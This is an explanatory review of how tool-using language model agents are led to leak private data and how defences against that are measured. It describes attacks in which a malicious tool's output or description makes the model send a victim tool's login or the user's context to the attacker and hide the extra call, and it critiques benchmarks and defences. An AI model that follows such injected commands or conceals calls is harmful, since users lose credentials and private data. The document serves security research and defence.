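# Defending tool-using language models against information theft, and measuring whether the defences work

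## How can an injected command make a model hand over private information?

A tool-learning system is a large language model (a program trained to predict how a text continues) together with the tools it can call and the software that runs those calls. A tool may search the web, read a mailbox, query a database or pay a bill. The model takes a request in ordinary language, works out the steps, picks a tool for each step and fills in the values that the tool needs. Companies usually sell these systems as AI agents. Third parties write many of the tools, and users install them from public marketplaces. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 20,000 tools on one such marketplace, mcp.so, and more than 934,000 on another, skillsmp.

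Information theft, which security researchers call exfiltration, occurs when private information reaches someone not entitled to it. An injected command is an instruction that an attacker places in text the model will read. It can be enough to make the model send out private information during an otherwise normal task, even if the attacker has no stolen password or software bug to exploit.

### A trip to Tokyo

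*Mimicking the Familiar* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced an automated attack named AutoCMD, illustrates the problem with a travel request. A user asks for a trip to Tokyo on a given date, with a hotel and a flight, and includes a login for the hotel site and another for the flight site. The system has four tools. Search_Site takes a destination and returns sights. Book_Hotel and Book_Flight each take a date, a username and a password and return a confirmation. Plan_Trip turns the results into an itinerary.

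A tool-using model works in a loop of observation, thought and action. It reads the output of the previous tool (observation), reasons about it in light of the earlier steps (thought), and decides which tool to call next and with what values, called arguments (action). The software then runs the tool and adds its output to the model's context, and the loop starts again. The context consists of the request, the conversation, the tool descriptions and everything the tools have returned.

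When both tools are honest, Book_Hotel receives the hotel login, Book_Flight receives the flight login, and neither has access to what the other received. Suppose an attacker wrote Book_Flight. The tool confirms the booking, but its output includes an extra instruction to call Book_Flight again with the hotel login. The model receives this instruction as its next observation, and the hotel login is still in the context because the user typed it there. The model therefore calls Book_Flight again with the hotel username and password as arguments, then calls Plan_Trip and returns a normal-looking itinerary. Book_Hotel is the victim tool, which means an honest tool whose inputs or outputs the attacker wants.

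Book_Flight got the data through the model, without accessing Book_Hotel directly. Current standards deliberately keep tools separate. In the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, a "server" offers tools and a "host" is the application that coordinates them with the model. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. The host keeps the full history and combines the context from all the servers. This design stops Book_Flight from querying Book_Hotel, but it also puts both logins in the host, where a language model that reads text from all the servers controls what is sent to each tool. The specification makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies, so whether anything checks the second call to Book_Flight depends on the application.

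### Three conditions for theft through a tool

In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide theft through a malicious tool into three necessary conditions. The model has to call the tool, it has to put private data in the arguments, and the tool's code has to send those arguments to the attacker. In the trip example, the model calls Book_Flight anyway because the user wants a flight, and forwarding the arguments takes very little code, so the theft depends on whether the model puts private data in them. Jia and colleagues argue that earlier research worked on getting a tool chosen and on hiding malicious code but largely neglected the second condition, even though a tool normally receives only the context that the model passes to it.

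A major exception is a tool that runs on the user's own machine, which Hu and colleagues point out inherits the agent's access to the file system. Agents often store valuable data there, including a memory of preferences and past interactions, a knowledge base of documents, and the credentials for outside services. A local tool can read those files and send them off without the model putting anything private into an argument, so an attacker only needs the model to call a tool that contains malicious code. The three conditions therefore apply to the theft of information that exists only in the running context, such as the current request and the record of earlier calls.

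File permissions and encryption can stop a tool from getting private information from disk, but they don't stop the model from passing that information to the tool in its arguments. Jia and colleagues showed this with the list of installed tools, which an agent typically stores in files. Their tool obtained the list through its arguments, without accessing the disk.

Such a list can reveal a user's interests, profession and employer, and an attacker can use it to choose which other tools to target. Requests and conversation histories can contain health conditions, finances, relationships and confidential work. Jiang and colleagues count the victim tool's outputs as well as its inputs as information that can be stolen, so the hotel confirmation would count as well as the hotel login.

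*From Allies to Adversaries* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, December 2024) describes ToolCommander, an earlier attack that stole users' requests. The attacker planted tools in a collection of more than 16,000 real programming interfaces. The first set gathered users' queries, which the attacker used to refine a second set. The second set disabled legitimate tools or steered the model towards a tool the attacker favoured. The conditions for success differ slightly from those in *ContextLeak* because a search component shortlisted tools for the model. The search has to retrieve the planted tool, the model has to run it, and the tool's response has to change what the model does next. Theft succeeded in up to 91.67% of cases. The models tested were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, which were small even in 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to how current models would fare.

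### Where the attacker's text enters

In the trip example, the command arrives in the output of a malicious tool. Jiang and colleagues assume that the attacker wrote one of the tools, does not know which tools ran before it, and can tamper with the traffic between honest tools and the model. When the command appears, the model has already called the malicious tool once for a good reason, so the attacker only needs the model to make another call containing data it should not share.

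An attacker can also use **the name and description of a malicious tool**. The model relies on these to choose a tool before any tool runs, so they can affect both whether it picks the malicious tool and what information it hands over in the first call. If the description of Book_Flight led the model to treat the hotel login as part of a flight booking, the model would send the login in the booking call itself, with no suspicious second call. *ContextLeak* uses this approach with descriptions that contain no overt command. Its attacker knows which agent product the victim uses, but not the underlying model, the request or the other installed tools.

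The remaining position is **hostile text returned by a legitimate tool**. Suppose all four travel tools are legitimate, but Search_Site fetches a page about Tokyo that a stranger has edited. This attacker owns no tool, so the attack doesn't require malicious code in one. Instead, it requires a legitimate tool that can send data outside the system, for instance by sending an email or loading a web address. Security engineers call such an exit point a sink.

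Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, point out that an attacker in this position may not need a command at all. If the user's own plan sends a message to an address that the model looks up, and the attacker wrote that address, the model will deliver the message to the attacker just by following the plan. They add that hostile text can cause harm well after the system has saved it. In their example, a system saves a doctored invoice on Monday, and the harm comes on Tuesday, when the user asks it to pay Monday's invoice.

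A defence against one of these positions may be useless against another. The table draws on accounts by Jia and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Girrens and Wang.

| Defence | Attacker position it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning names and descriptions before installation | Name and description, with visible signs of manipulation | Descriptions with no overt command; anything that arrives during the task |
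| Analysing a tool's code | A malicious tool whose behaviour shows up under analysis | Behaviour that appears only in real use; hostile text from honest tools |
| Training the model to avoid suspicious tools | Name and description | Tools that look ordinary; hostile text in outputs |
| Inspecting tool results for commands | Output of a malicious tool, or hostile text from an honest one | Names and descriptions |
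| Planning every step before reading any output | Output of a malicious tool, or hostile text from an honest one | Descriptions that the planner reads; hostile values inside a sound plan |
| Labelling data by source and permitted readers (information-flow control) | Hostile values as well as hostile commands | Mistakes in the labels and policies |
| Screening each call before it runs | Any, since the check looks at the call itself | Thefts that resemble legitimate calls |
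| File permissions and encryption | Malicious code that reads the disk | Data that the model passes as arguments |

Defences in the same family can make different assumptions about which text an attacker controls. Girrens and Wang contrast CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that hides tool outputs from the model that plans, with ACE, which also hides the descriptions of the installed tools. Both would keep the sentence injected by the malicious Book_Flight in the trip example from altering the plan, but only ACE was designed for a Book_Flight whose description is written to manipulate the planner.

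### Why the model follows a stranger's text

Attacks of this kind have been called prompt injection since 2022, after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by telling the database which part is the command and which part is data, so that it cannot execute the data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models offer no place to apply such a fix. A model receives one sequence of tokens, the small pieces into which it divides text, and predicts the next one. Nothing in that operation treats instructions differently from other text. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that someone without them can exploit.

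Developers wrap each stretch of text in tags that give its role (system, user, tool and so on) and train the model to obey users and to treat tool text as information only. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models internally represent text according to its tag. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a word. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then gave four models text that users had written, but tagged it as tool output. The probe still assigned it a 76–88% probability of being user text and never more than a 20% probability of being tool text, which shows that what the text sounded like outweighed its tag.

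The same measurement correlated with theft. Ye and colleagues wrote a command asking for a private file, placed it in web pages using 212 different framings, and had an agent summarise the pages. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. This is good evidence for the mechanism in the models whose internals they could examine, which had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, but it remains an inference for the largest commercial models. Confusion also doesn't make every command work. In a separate test by the same researchers, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one. The researchers attribute this resistance to memorised attack patterns, in which case new patterns could still succeed.

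Models have since become much better at resisting these attacks. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported results on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks that the security firm Gray Swan had collected with government institutes and other developers. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 129 browser scenarios, no attack succeeded once Anthropic turned on its additional safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* compared that result with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

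Both can be right. The results show that thefts can become rare, which matters a great deal to users, but a model with a low theft rate may still not reliably distinguish instructions from data. The browser result also depended partly on a classifier outside the model that blocks dangerous calls. Anthropic defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results, so its figures don't cover malicious instructions in a tool's description. Deployed products were still failing that same month. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days.

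### The lethal trifecta

If nobody can guarantee how the model will react to hostile text, it makes sense to ask what a successful command could achieve. The best-known answer comes from Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. It is very hard to identify every tool that provides the third, because a tool that loads an image from the web or shows the user a link to click can send out stolen text in the address.

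These are properties of a system, whereas the conditions in *ContextLeak* are the steps of one particular theft. Willison's test therefore also covers systems with no malicious tools. His example is a GitHub server for the Model Context Protocol that could read public bug reports (which anyone may write), open private code repositories, and publish proposed changes. This one tool had all three capabilities, though it was not malicious. A malicious tool supplies two of the three, because its output is untrusted content and it can send data out through its own connection. A user who installs the malicious Book_Flight supplies the third by mentioning something private.

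Willison lists more than a dozen cases in commercial products between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack, Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitLab's chatbot. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave. No vendor can do this for a user who mixes tools from several sources. Willison's only advice to such users is to avoid combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The advice is sound but often impractical. Booking the trip to Tokyo, for example, requires using the hotel login, reading what the flight tool returns and sending data to both booking sites.

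## What has to be measured to say that a defence works?

Tasks like the Tokyo booking can't avoid the lethal trifecta, so they need a defence. Researchers usually rate a defence by the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, measured with and without the defence. Studies define that goal differently. Some researchers count only thefts that the user can't see, while others count any private detail in a message between two parts of the same system. A drop from 70% to 5% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted.

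### Stolen, and stolen unseen

Jiang and colleagues measured AutoCMD, the attack behind the Tokyo example, with three rates:

- Inference Exposing Rate (IER): the share of attacks that show on the user's screen, either because the system stops early or because the displayed steps change (for example, by including a second call to Book_Flight).
- Theft Success Rate (TSR): the share of attacks in which the malicious tool receives information that matches the victim tool's inputs or outputs.
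- ASR_Theft: the share of attacks that steal the information and leave no trace on the screen.

ASR_Theft makes sense from the attacker's side, since a user who notices a theft may change the password and remove the tool. It is an odd main measure for users, who lose the password whether or not they notice. Suppose that 70 of 100 attacks steal the hotel login without showing anything on the screen. A developer then adds a panel that lists every tool call in red. All 70 logins still reach the attacker, so TSR stays at 70%, but ASR_Theft falls from 70% to zero because the user can now see the thefts. The panel does help a user whose password was stolen, since a password can be changed, but it helps very little if the stolen item is a diagnosis, which can't be.

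In the study, the strongest defence on ToolBench, one of the test systems, cut ASR_Theft to 7.3%, but TSR was still 55.9%. Taken at face value, those figures mean nearly half of all attacks stole the data and left a visible trace.

A rise in IER is also hard to interpret alone. A task that stops early counts as exposed, so IER rises both when a defence halts the booking before any data leaves and when the theft succeeds in plain view. Only TSR separates the two cases, so it is the first figure to check to find out whether information got out.

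### Figures that cannot all be right

Under these definitions, an attack counts towards ASR_Theft only if it counts towards TSR and not towards IER, so ASR_Theft cannot exceed TSR or 100 minus IER. The published ASR_Theft figures for AutoCMD without any defence often exceed these limits. All values in the table are percentages, and those for the first six systems are averages over input theft and output theft.

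| System | IER | TSR | Highest possible ASR_Theft | Published ASR_Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | 41.8 | 73.3 | 58.2 | 71.9 |
| ToolEyes | 27.1 | 83.4 | 72.9 | 82.4 |
| AutoGen | 46.6 | 95.1 | 53.4 | 88.2 |
| LangChain | 3.2 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| KwaiAgents | 20.2 | 93.6 | 79.8 | 90.4 |
| QwenAgent | 12.8 | 89.4 | 87.2 | 80.9 |
| Manus | 51.4 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 34.3 |

On ToolBench, 41.8% of AutoCMD's attacks showed on the screen (the IER), so at most 58.2% could have been both successful and unseen (the ASR_Theft). The published ASR_Theft is 71.9%. A simpler attack, which used one fixed command to steal inputs on ToolEyes, has the same problem. Its IER is 99.0%, so its ASR_Theft can't exceed 1%, but the published figure is 46.8%.

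The results for Manus, a commercial agent, break the other limit, because they include more unseen thefts than thefts. Jiang and colleagues ran 35 cases on it, and the three percentages correspond to 18 exposed attacks, 8 thefts and 12 unseen thefts. Swapping the last two numbers would remove the contradiction, and there is some reason to suspect such a slip. In the February 2025 preprint, Jiang and colleagues gave one comparison attack on ToolBench a TSR of 16.4% and an ASR_Theft of 21.0%, which is also impossible, and the conference version published that July swaps the two. However, their text on Manus also gives 34.3%, or 12 of 35, as the ASR_Theft, which is evidence against a slip. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for 12 successes in 35 cases extends from about 21% to 51%.

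A swap would not make the ToolBench row consistent, because both 73.3 and 71.9 are above the ceiling. Perhaps the researchers calculated IER over a different set of attacks from the other two rates, or used a looser test of exposure for it. The paper doesn't mention either possibility or comment on the discrepancy. The team released its code, so checking the scripts that compute the rates could explain it.

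The thefts may still have happened, because TSR doesn't depend on what the user sees, and a TSR of 73.3% on ToolBench is compatible with everything else in that row except ASR_Theft. But the discrepancy makes the benefit of a defence uncertain when it is measured by ASR_Theft. The strongest defence on ToolBench appears to have lowered ASR_Theft by 64.6 percentage points, from 71.9% to 7.3%. If the IER is correct, the starting point was at most 58.2% and the reduction at most 50.9 points, which would still be a large effect.

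### How much leaked

TSR treats a theft as all or nothing, which suits a password. A conversation can leak in part, and Jia and colleagues used graded measures for this in *ContextLeak*. Their edit distance score compares the private text C with the arguments A that the model passed to the malicious tool:

EDS = 1 − Lev(A, C) / max(|A|, |C|)

Lev(A, C) is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn A into C. The bars stand for length in tokens. A score of 1 means an exact copy.

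If each word counts as one token, the request "book a flight to Tokyo for my heart surgery Friday" has ten tokens. If the model passes on "book a flight to Tokyo Friday", four words are missing and the score is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. If it passes on only "heart surgery", eight words are missing and the score is 0.2, although this leak is more damaging. Padding also lowers the score. If the model sends the whole request inside a 40-word argument, the attacker gets everything, but the score is 0.25. The score measures how closely the arguments copy the text, so it is a fair proxy for harm only when every part of the text is about equally sensitive.

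Paraphrased leaks also score low on edit distance, so Jia and colleagues added an embedding similarity. A small language model converts each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. On users' requests, one of the comparison attacks scored 0.20 for edit distance and 0.77 for embedding similarity. The higher score may reflect a paraphrased leak, or just two texts on the same subject.

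Recall works better for separate items, such as the names of installed tools. It is the number of private items that leaked divided by the number that could have leaked. Precision is the share of the items the attacker collected that are genuine. If a user has five tools and the arguments name four, three of them correctly, recall is 3/5 and precision is 3/4. Recall matters more to the victim, who loses nothing when the attacker collects wrong names. Jia and colleagues required an exact match for each name, so a nearly complete name did not count as a leak.

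All of these scores cover only the users whose agent had selected the malicious tool, so an attack that almost never works can still score high. One simple attack in the comparison had an edit distance score of 0.84 on users' requests, but agents selected its tool only 14% of the time. ToolHijacker, an attack designed to get a tool selected, scored 0.74 with a selection rate of 85%. If an unselected tool counts as a leak of zero, the average over all users is the score times the selection rate, which reverses the ranking, with 0.63 for ToolHijacker and 0.12 for the simple attack.

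Results for a defence can be misread in the same way. When Jia and colleagues used a model fine-tuned with StruQ, a method for resisting injected commands, the edit distance score on users' requests rose from 0.69 to 0.75, but the selection rate fell from 43% to 8%, so the average leak over all users fell from about 0.30 to 0.06. In their test on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it selected the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases with a score of 0.77, so the average leak was about 0.17.

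### Where it leaked

Every measure so far covers only data sent through the arguments of a malicious tool. When several agents share a task, private data can also spread through their messages and shared memory without appearing in the final answer. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned a clean appointment confirmation.

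AgentLeak is a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a vault of private fields (typically 29) and a list of the fields that the task needs (typically 3). Two domain experts agreed on the list. The software records seven channels: the final answer, messages between agents, tool arguments, tool outputs, shared memory, logs and saved files. A leak occurs when a private field that is not on the list appears in a channel. The channel leakage rate is the share of runs with at least one leak in a given channel, so a run that leaks one field counts the same as a run that leaks twenty.

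In multi-agent runs with five models, all from 2024, information leaked through the final answer in 27.2% of runs, through messages between agents in 68.8% and through shared memory in 46.7%. At least one of the three leaked in 68.9%. Checking only final answers would therefore have missed about 61% of the runs that leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues conclude that such a check misses 41.7% of violations, but that is the difference in percentage points between 68.9% and 27.2%.

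These rates include leaks that are not theft. Half of the scenarios contain no attacker, and a medical record sent between two agents of the same hospital has not yet left the hospital. El Yagoubi and colleagues count such a message because organisations should limit internal sharing too under data protection law, and because each extra copy is another that could be stolen. Tool arguments are the channel that matters for a malicious tool like Book_Flight. AgentLeak records that channel, but its large-scale results cover only final answers, messages between agents and shared memory.

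Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, separate internal use from theft more clearly. For each attempt by an attacker, they list the private units (such as memory records or documents) that the system selected for its work, and the units that the attacker could recover from what they could see. The first list is internal exposure and the second is leakage. Total leakage is the number of different units recovered over all attempts. If the system loads five records and the attacker can read three, exposure is five and leakage is three. A second attempt that yields the same three records adds nothing to total leakage.

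Their attacker is a user who questions the system, not the author of a tool, but the same accounting applies if tool arguments are treated as the output the attacker sees. Their experiments also give a reason not to rely on exact matching, since judging leaks by meaning revealed disclosures useful to an attacker that exact matching had missed.

### Errors and false alarms

A person or program judging whether a passage contains private information can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless passages flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful ones missed. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested their detector on 1,000 passages. Searching for planted marker strings raised no false alarms but found only 8% of the leaks, since most were paraphrases. Adding pattern matching and a language model as judge raised the share of leaks found to 93.4%, with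 a false positive rate of 4.8%. With a detector like this, a defended system that leaks nothing could still have a measured leak rate near 5%.

Making the judge stricter about declaring a match means it flags fewer harmless passages but misses more leaks. At the most lenient setting tested, it flagged 12.4% of harmless passages and missed 2.8% of leaks. At the strictest, it flagged 1.2% of harmless passages and missed 21.3% of leaks.

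The same two rates describe a defence that screens tool calls, and here the rarity of attacks matters a great deal. Suppose that one call in 10,000 is malicious, and that a screening tool catches every malicious call but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 calls it raises one correct alarm and about 100 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. In general, if p is the share of calls that are malicious, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, then

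share of alarms that are real = (1 − FNR) × p / [(1 − FNR) × p + FPR × (1 − p)]

Researchers often test detectors on sets in which half of the items are malicious. On such a set, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real. If one call in 10,000 is an attack, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01% for real alarms to be as common as false ones. Each false alarm either blocks something the user wanted or asks the user to approve it, and people who approve 100 harmless calls in a row are likely to approve the next one too. Scanning before installation produces fewer false alarms because it happens once per tool. At a false positive rate of 1%, scanning a marketplace of 20,000 honest tools would wrongly flag about 200.

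A low false positive rate does not show that a detector works, because a detector that never raises an alarm has no false positives. Jia and colleagues tested four detectors on 200 malicious and 200 honest tool descriptions. None flagged more than 2% of the honest descriptions, but each missed at least 97% of the malicious ones.

A defence can also prevent every theft by stopping the agent from doing anything. Researchers therefore measure utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, both with and without an attack. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) ran an undefended GPT-4o mini agent on the AgentDojo benchmark, and it completed 70.1% of tasks in normal use and 47.2% under attack. A defended agent that completes 55% of tasks would look worse than the undefended agent if compared with the first figure, but better if compared with the second.

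The choice of tasks also affects measured utility. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, found that existing benchmarks mostly set tasks that the user's request specifies in full. An agent can complete many of these even if a defence makes it ignore instructions in tool outputs. Real tasks often depend on what the agent finds along the way, for example when a user asks it to follow the steps in a configuration file. A defence that discards those steps keeps its utility score on the usual benchmarks but fails on such tasks.

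### What the common benchmarks count as a success

Most published results for defences come from a few shared benchmarks, which researchers built to study injected commands in general. The table lists these benchmarks alongside the studies described above.

| Test | Source of the attack | What counts as success for the attacker | Does it test confidentiality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCMD study | Output of a malicious tool | Theft with nothing visible to the user | Yes, most directly through TSR |
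| ContextLeak | Name and description of a malicious tool | Selection of the tool, and the amount of context in its arguments | Yes |
| AgentDojo | Text returned by honest tools | The attacker's action has taken effect | In some cases |
| Agent Security Bench | Several, including requests, tool outputs and memory | The agent uses the attacker's chosen tool | Only indirectly |
| InjecAgent, data-stealing cases | Text returned by honest tools | The agent fetches private data and sends it to the attacker | Yes |
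| AgentLeak | None in half of the scenarios; otherwise outside content, tools or other agents | A forbidden field appears in a channel | Yes, including leaks without an attacker |

*AgentDojo* (2024) contains 97 realistic user tasks and 629 security test cases, each of which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The agent works in a simulated office, bank, travel service or Slack workspace, and the attacker's text appears where a stranger's text normally would, such as in the body of an email. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), fixed program code inspects the state of the simulated world after the run, for instance to check whether an email went out or money moved. *AgentLeak* is therefore misleading when it describes the benchmark as checking only final outputs. Inspecting the state is more reliable than asking a language model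 to judge, but it can miss a leak that changes nothing in the simulated world, such as a private detail in a search query, unless the test also examines the tool calls.

AgentDojo's overall attack success rate combines different kinds of harm. Sending calendar entries to an outside server breaches confidentiality. An unauthorised bank transfer breaches integrity, meaning that the attacker made the system do something wrong, but it may reveal nothing private. A defence that stopped every such transfer but no information theft would still lower the overall rate. Measuring protection against information theft therefore requires separate results for each type of attacker goal.

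Agent Security Bench measures information theft less directly. An attack succeeds if the agent uses the tool the attacker wanted it to use. The stated purpose of some of these tools is data theft, but the score depends on whether the agent calls the tool, not on whether the arguments contain private information. This is close to what *ContextLeak* calls a selection rate.

InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark, has 510 cases of direct harm, such as an unwanted payment, and 544 cases of data theft. In a theft case, the agent must call a tool that retrieves private information, such as a saved address, and then send the result to the attacker. The benchmark reports the attack success rate for each step, which shows whether a defence stopped the agent from reading the data or from sending it. It also reports rates for all cases and for those in which the model produced a usable response, since a weak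 model can seem safe because it garbles its tool calls. The benchmark simulates legitimate tools that return hostile text, so it doesn't cover a malicious tool, such as a Book_Flight that requests data already in the context.

Results on one kind of test transfer poorly to another. Ma and Schmid ran several defences on AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench and AgentLeak with the same model and software. Faramesh cut the attack success rate on Agent Security Bench from 91.65% to zero, but 93.95% of AgentLeak runs still had a leak, the same as with no defence. DRIFT cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 31.48% to 2.38%, but 72.18% of AgentLeak runs still had a leak. Ma and Schmid were promoting a rival design, and AgentLeak's broad definition of a leak penalises defences that weren't designed to limit internal sharing. Even so, a low attack success rate on a benchmark of unwanted actions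 is weak evidence that private data stays private.

Research on attacks, like the benchmarks, focuses more on integrity than on confidentiality. Of the 37 attack papers in the survey by Wang, Li and colleagues, 30 studied attacks on integrity and only 4 studied attacks on confidentiality.

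## How well did the first defences built for theft between tools work?

The AutoCMD study is an early exception to this focus on integrity. Jiang and colleagues measured how often one tool could steal another's data, then built three defences against the attack, called InferCheck, ParamCheck and DAST. They tested the defences on ToolBench and ToolEyes, which ran on Meta's Llama 3 70B, and on AutoGen, which ran on GPT-4 and divides a task among agents that talk in a group chat.

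The researchers collected 1,260 tasks from the three systems, excluding any that the systems could not finish, usually because an outside tool was unavailable. They used 1,008 tasks to develop the attack and kept 252 for testing. AutoCMD writes a different command for each malicious tool, and its training rewarded commands that obtained the victim tool's data without changing what the user saw.

Both models are now several generations old, so the theft rates without a defence reflect how models of that period behaved. How much each defence changed those rates is of more lasting interest.

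### What each defence inspects

**InferCheck** monitors the system while it runs. It checks the text shown to the user and warns about anything irregular. It also tracks changes in the system's plan and memory to detect data moving somewhere unexpected.

In the Tokyo trip example, the text on the screen reveals the theft only if it includes the extra call to Book_Flight, which AutoCMD tries to hide. The theft is easier to detect in the memory. The hotel login arrives with the user's request and goes to Book_Hotel. When it also goes to Book_Flight, InferCheck reports that one tool's data is reaching several tools. But the travel date legitimately goes to both booking tools too, so InferCheck needs a rule that separates a date from a password, which Jiang and colleagues do not give.

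**ParamCheck** first compares a tool's parameters (the blanks that the model fills in) with what the tool needs for its job. The malicious Book_Flight passes this check because it asks only for a date, a username and a password, which a flight booking requires. ParamCheck also records the traffic between the model and the tool, and compares the arguments in each call with the information that belongs to that tool. The record for Book_Flight contains the flight login, but the second call contains the hotel login, so ParamCheck reports a mismatch.

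This comparison works only if it starts from a correct record. If a tool's description led the model to include the hotel login in the first booking call, there would be no earlier call to compare it with.

**Dynamic application security testing (DAST)** is a long-established practice of running a program and probing it for faults. Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the details of a tool and asked it to write security tests for abnormal function calls and abnormal data flows. They ran the tests through the tool and the model and inspected the failures. A test of Book_Flight might ask the model to book a hotel and a flight, with an invented login for each. The study's malicious version of Book_Flight adds its command to every reply, whether or not the booking succeeds, so almost any test that runs the tool will expose the command. The test fails if the model then calls Book_Flight again with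 the hotel login.

### What the defences changed

The table gives the results, as percentages, from the version published in July 2025. IER is the share of attacks that showed on the user's screen, TSR is the share that stole the data, and ASR_Theft is the share that stole it unseen. An asterisk marks each ASR_Theft that is too high to be consistent with the IER beside it.

| System | Defence | IER | TSR | ASR_Theft |
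|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | None | 41.8 | 73.3 | 71.9* |
| ToolBench | InferCheck | 43.5 | 50.5 | 20.6 |
| ToolBench | ParamCheck | 50.6 | 62.8 | 18.3 |
| ToolBench | DAST | 54.4 | 55.9 | 7.3 |
| ToolEyes | None | 27.1 | 83.4 | 82.4* |
| ToolEyes | InferCheck | 46.2 | 88.0 | 66.4* |
| ToolEyes | ParamCheck | 51.5 | 54.1 | 16.5 |
| ToolEyes | DAST | 30.5 | 26.4 | 1.7 |
| AutoGen | None | 46.6 | 95.1 | 88.2* |
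| AutoGen | InferCheck | 51.3 | 95.1 | 80.3* |
| AutoGen | ParamCheck | 62.8 | 90.4 | 73.5* |
| AutoGen | DAST | 40.1 | 42.8 | 2.7 |

Of Jiang and colleagues' defences, only DAST reduced ASR_Theft by more than 60 percentage points on all three systems. ParamCheck did so only on ToolEyes, and InferCheck did so on none. On AutoGen, InferCheck lowered ASR_Theft by 7.9 points but prevented no thefts, since TSR stayed at 95.1%. The researchers nevertheless conclude that their defences protect the systems effectively, citing a reduction of over 60% in ASR_Theft.

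DAST looks less effective when measured by TSR. It prevented a little over half of the thefts on AutoGen and about two-thirds on ToolEyes, but fewer than a quarter on ToolBench. On ToolBench, InferCheck had the lowest TSR of the three defences but the highest ASR_Theft.

That reversal is too small to support a ranking. Jiang and colleagues do not report how the 252 test tasks were divided, but if each system had 84, the 5.4-point gap between InferCheck and DAST would amount to four or five tasks. On ToolEyes, TSR rose by 4.6 points when InferCheck was on. That rise is probably noise, because InferCheck only looks for irregularities and is unlikely to have caused extra thefts. DAST's advantage on ToolEyes and AutoGen is far too large to be noise of this kind.

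It is unclear why the two checks that appear to need less computation did so badly on AutoGen. The researchers suggest elsewhere in the paper that a stronger model may understand abnormal commands better and so carry them out more readily. They also attribute 56% of the attacks that were visible on screen to models misunderstanding the command, and give Llama 3 70B as an example of a model that may fail to hide a call when told to. GPT-4 might therefore have left less for InferCheck to detect. But AutoGen had the highest exposure rate (IER) of the three systems before any defence was added, which fits this explanation poorly. AutoGen also differs from the other two systems in its group chat, and no experiment separated the effect of the model from that of the design.

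### Did the warnings come too late?

The gap between TSR and ASR_Theft also makes it unclear what DAST did once it had found a malicious tool. If it had simply removed every tool that failed a test, the remaining tools would have gone on stealing as before, mostly unseen, and the two rates would have fallen in roughly the same proportion. On ToolBench, however, TSR fell by 24% and ASR_Theft by 90%, or by 87% if ASR_Theft really started at 58.2%, the highest value the IER allows. Removal alone could produce this result only if the tests happened to catch the tools whose thefts would have gone unseen and pass those whose thefts would have been noticed.

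A likelier explanation is that the defences warned of theft but did not block it. In Jiang and colleagues' diagram, all three procedures end in a warning, and in the text, InferCheck and ParamCheck notify users and developers. Neither the diagram nor the text includes a step that cancels a call or uninstalls a tool. If ParamCheck detects the hotel login in traffic that has already reached Book_Flight, the user is warned only after the attacker has the password.

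The published rates support part of this account. With DAST on, 40.1% of attacks on AutoGen were visible on the screen. Subtracting ASR_Theft from TSR gives the share that stole data in plain view, which is also 40.1%, so every exposed attack succeeded. On ToolBench, 54.4% of attacks were exposed and 48.6% stole data in plain view, so the system seldom stopped in time even when an attack was exposed.

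A defence that works by warning the user should raise the exposure rate (IER), but on AutoGen the IER fell from 46.6% to 40.1%. If the starting IER is right, at least 41.7% of attacks were already stealing information in view of the user before DAST was added, and DAST removed nearly all of the unseen thefts. It is unclear why testing the tool would do that. The paper does not explain how the experiment handled warnings, so the cause of the drop in ASR_Theft remains unknown.

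### Inputs, outputs and the preprint

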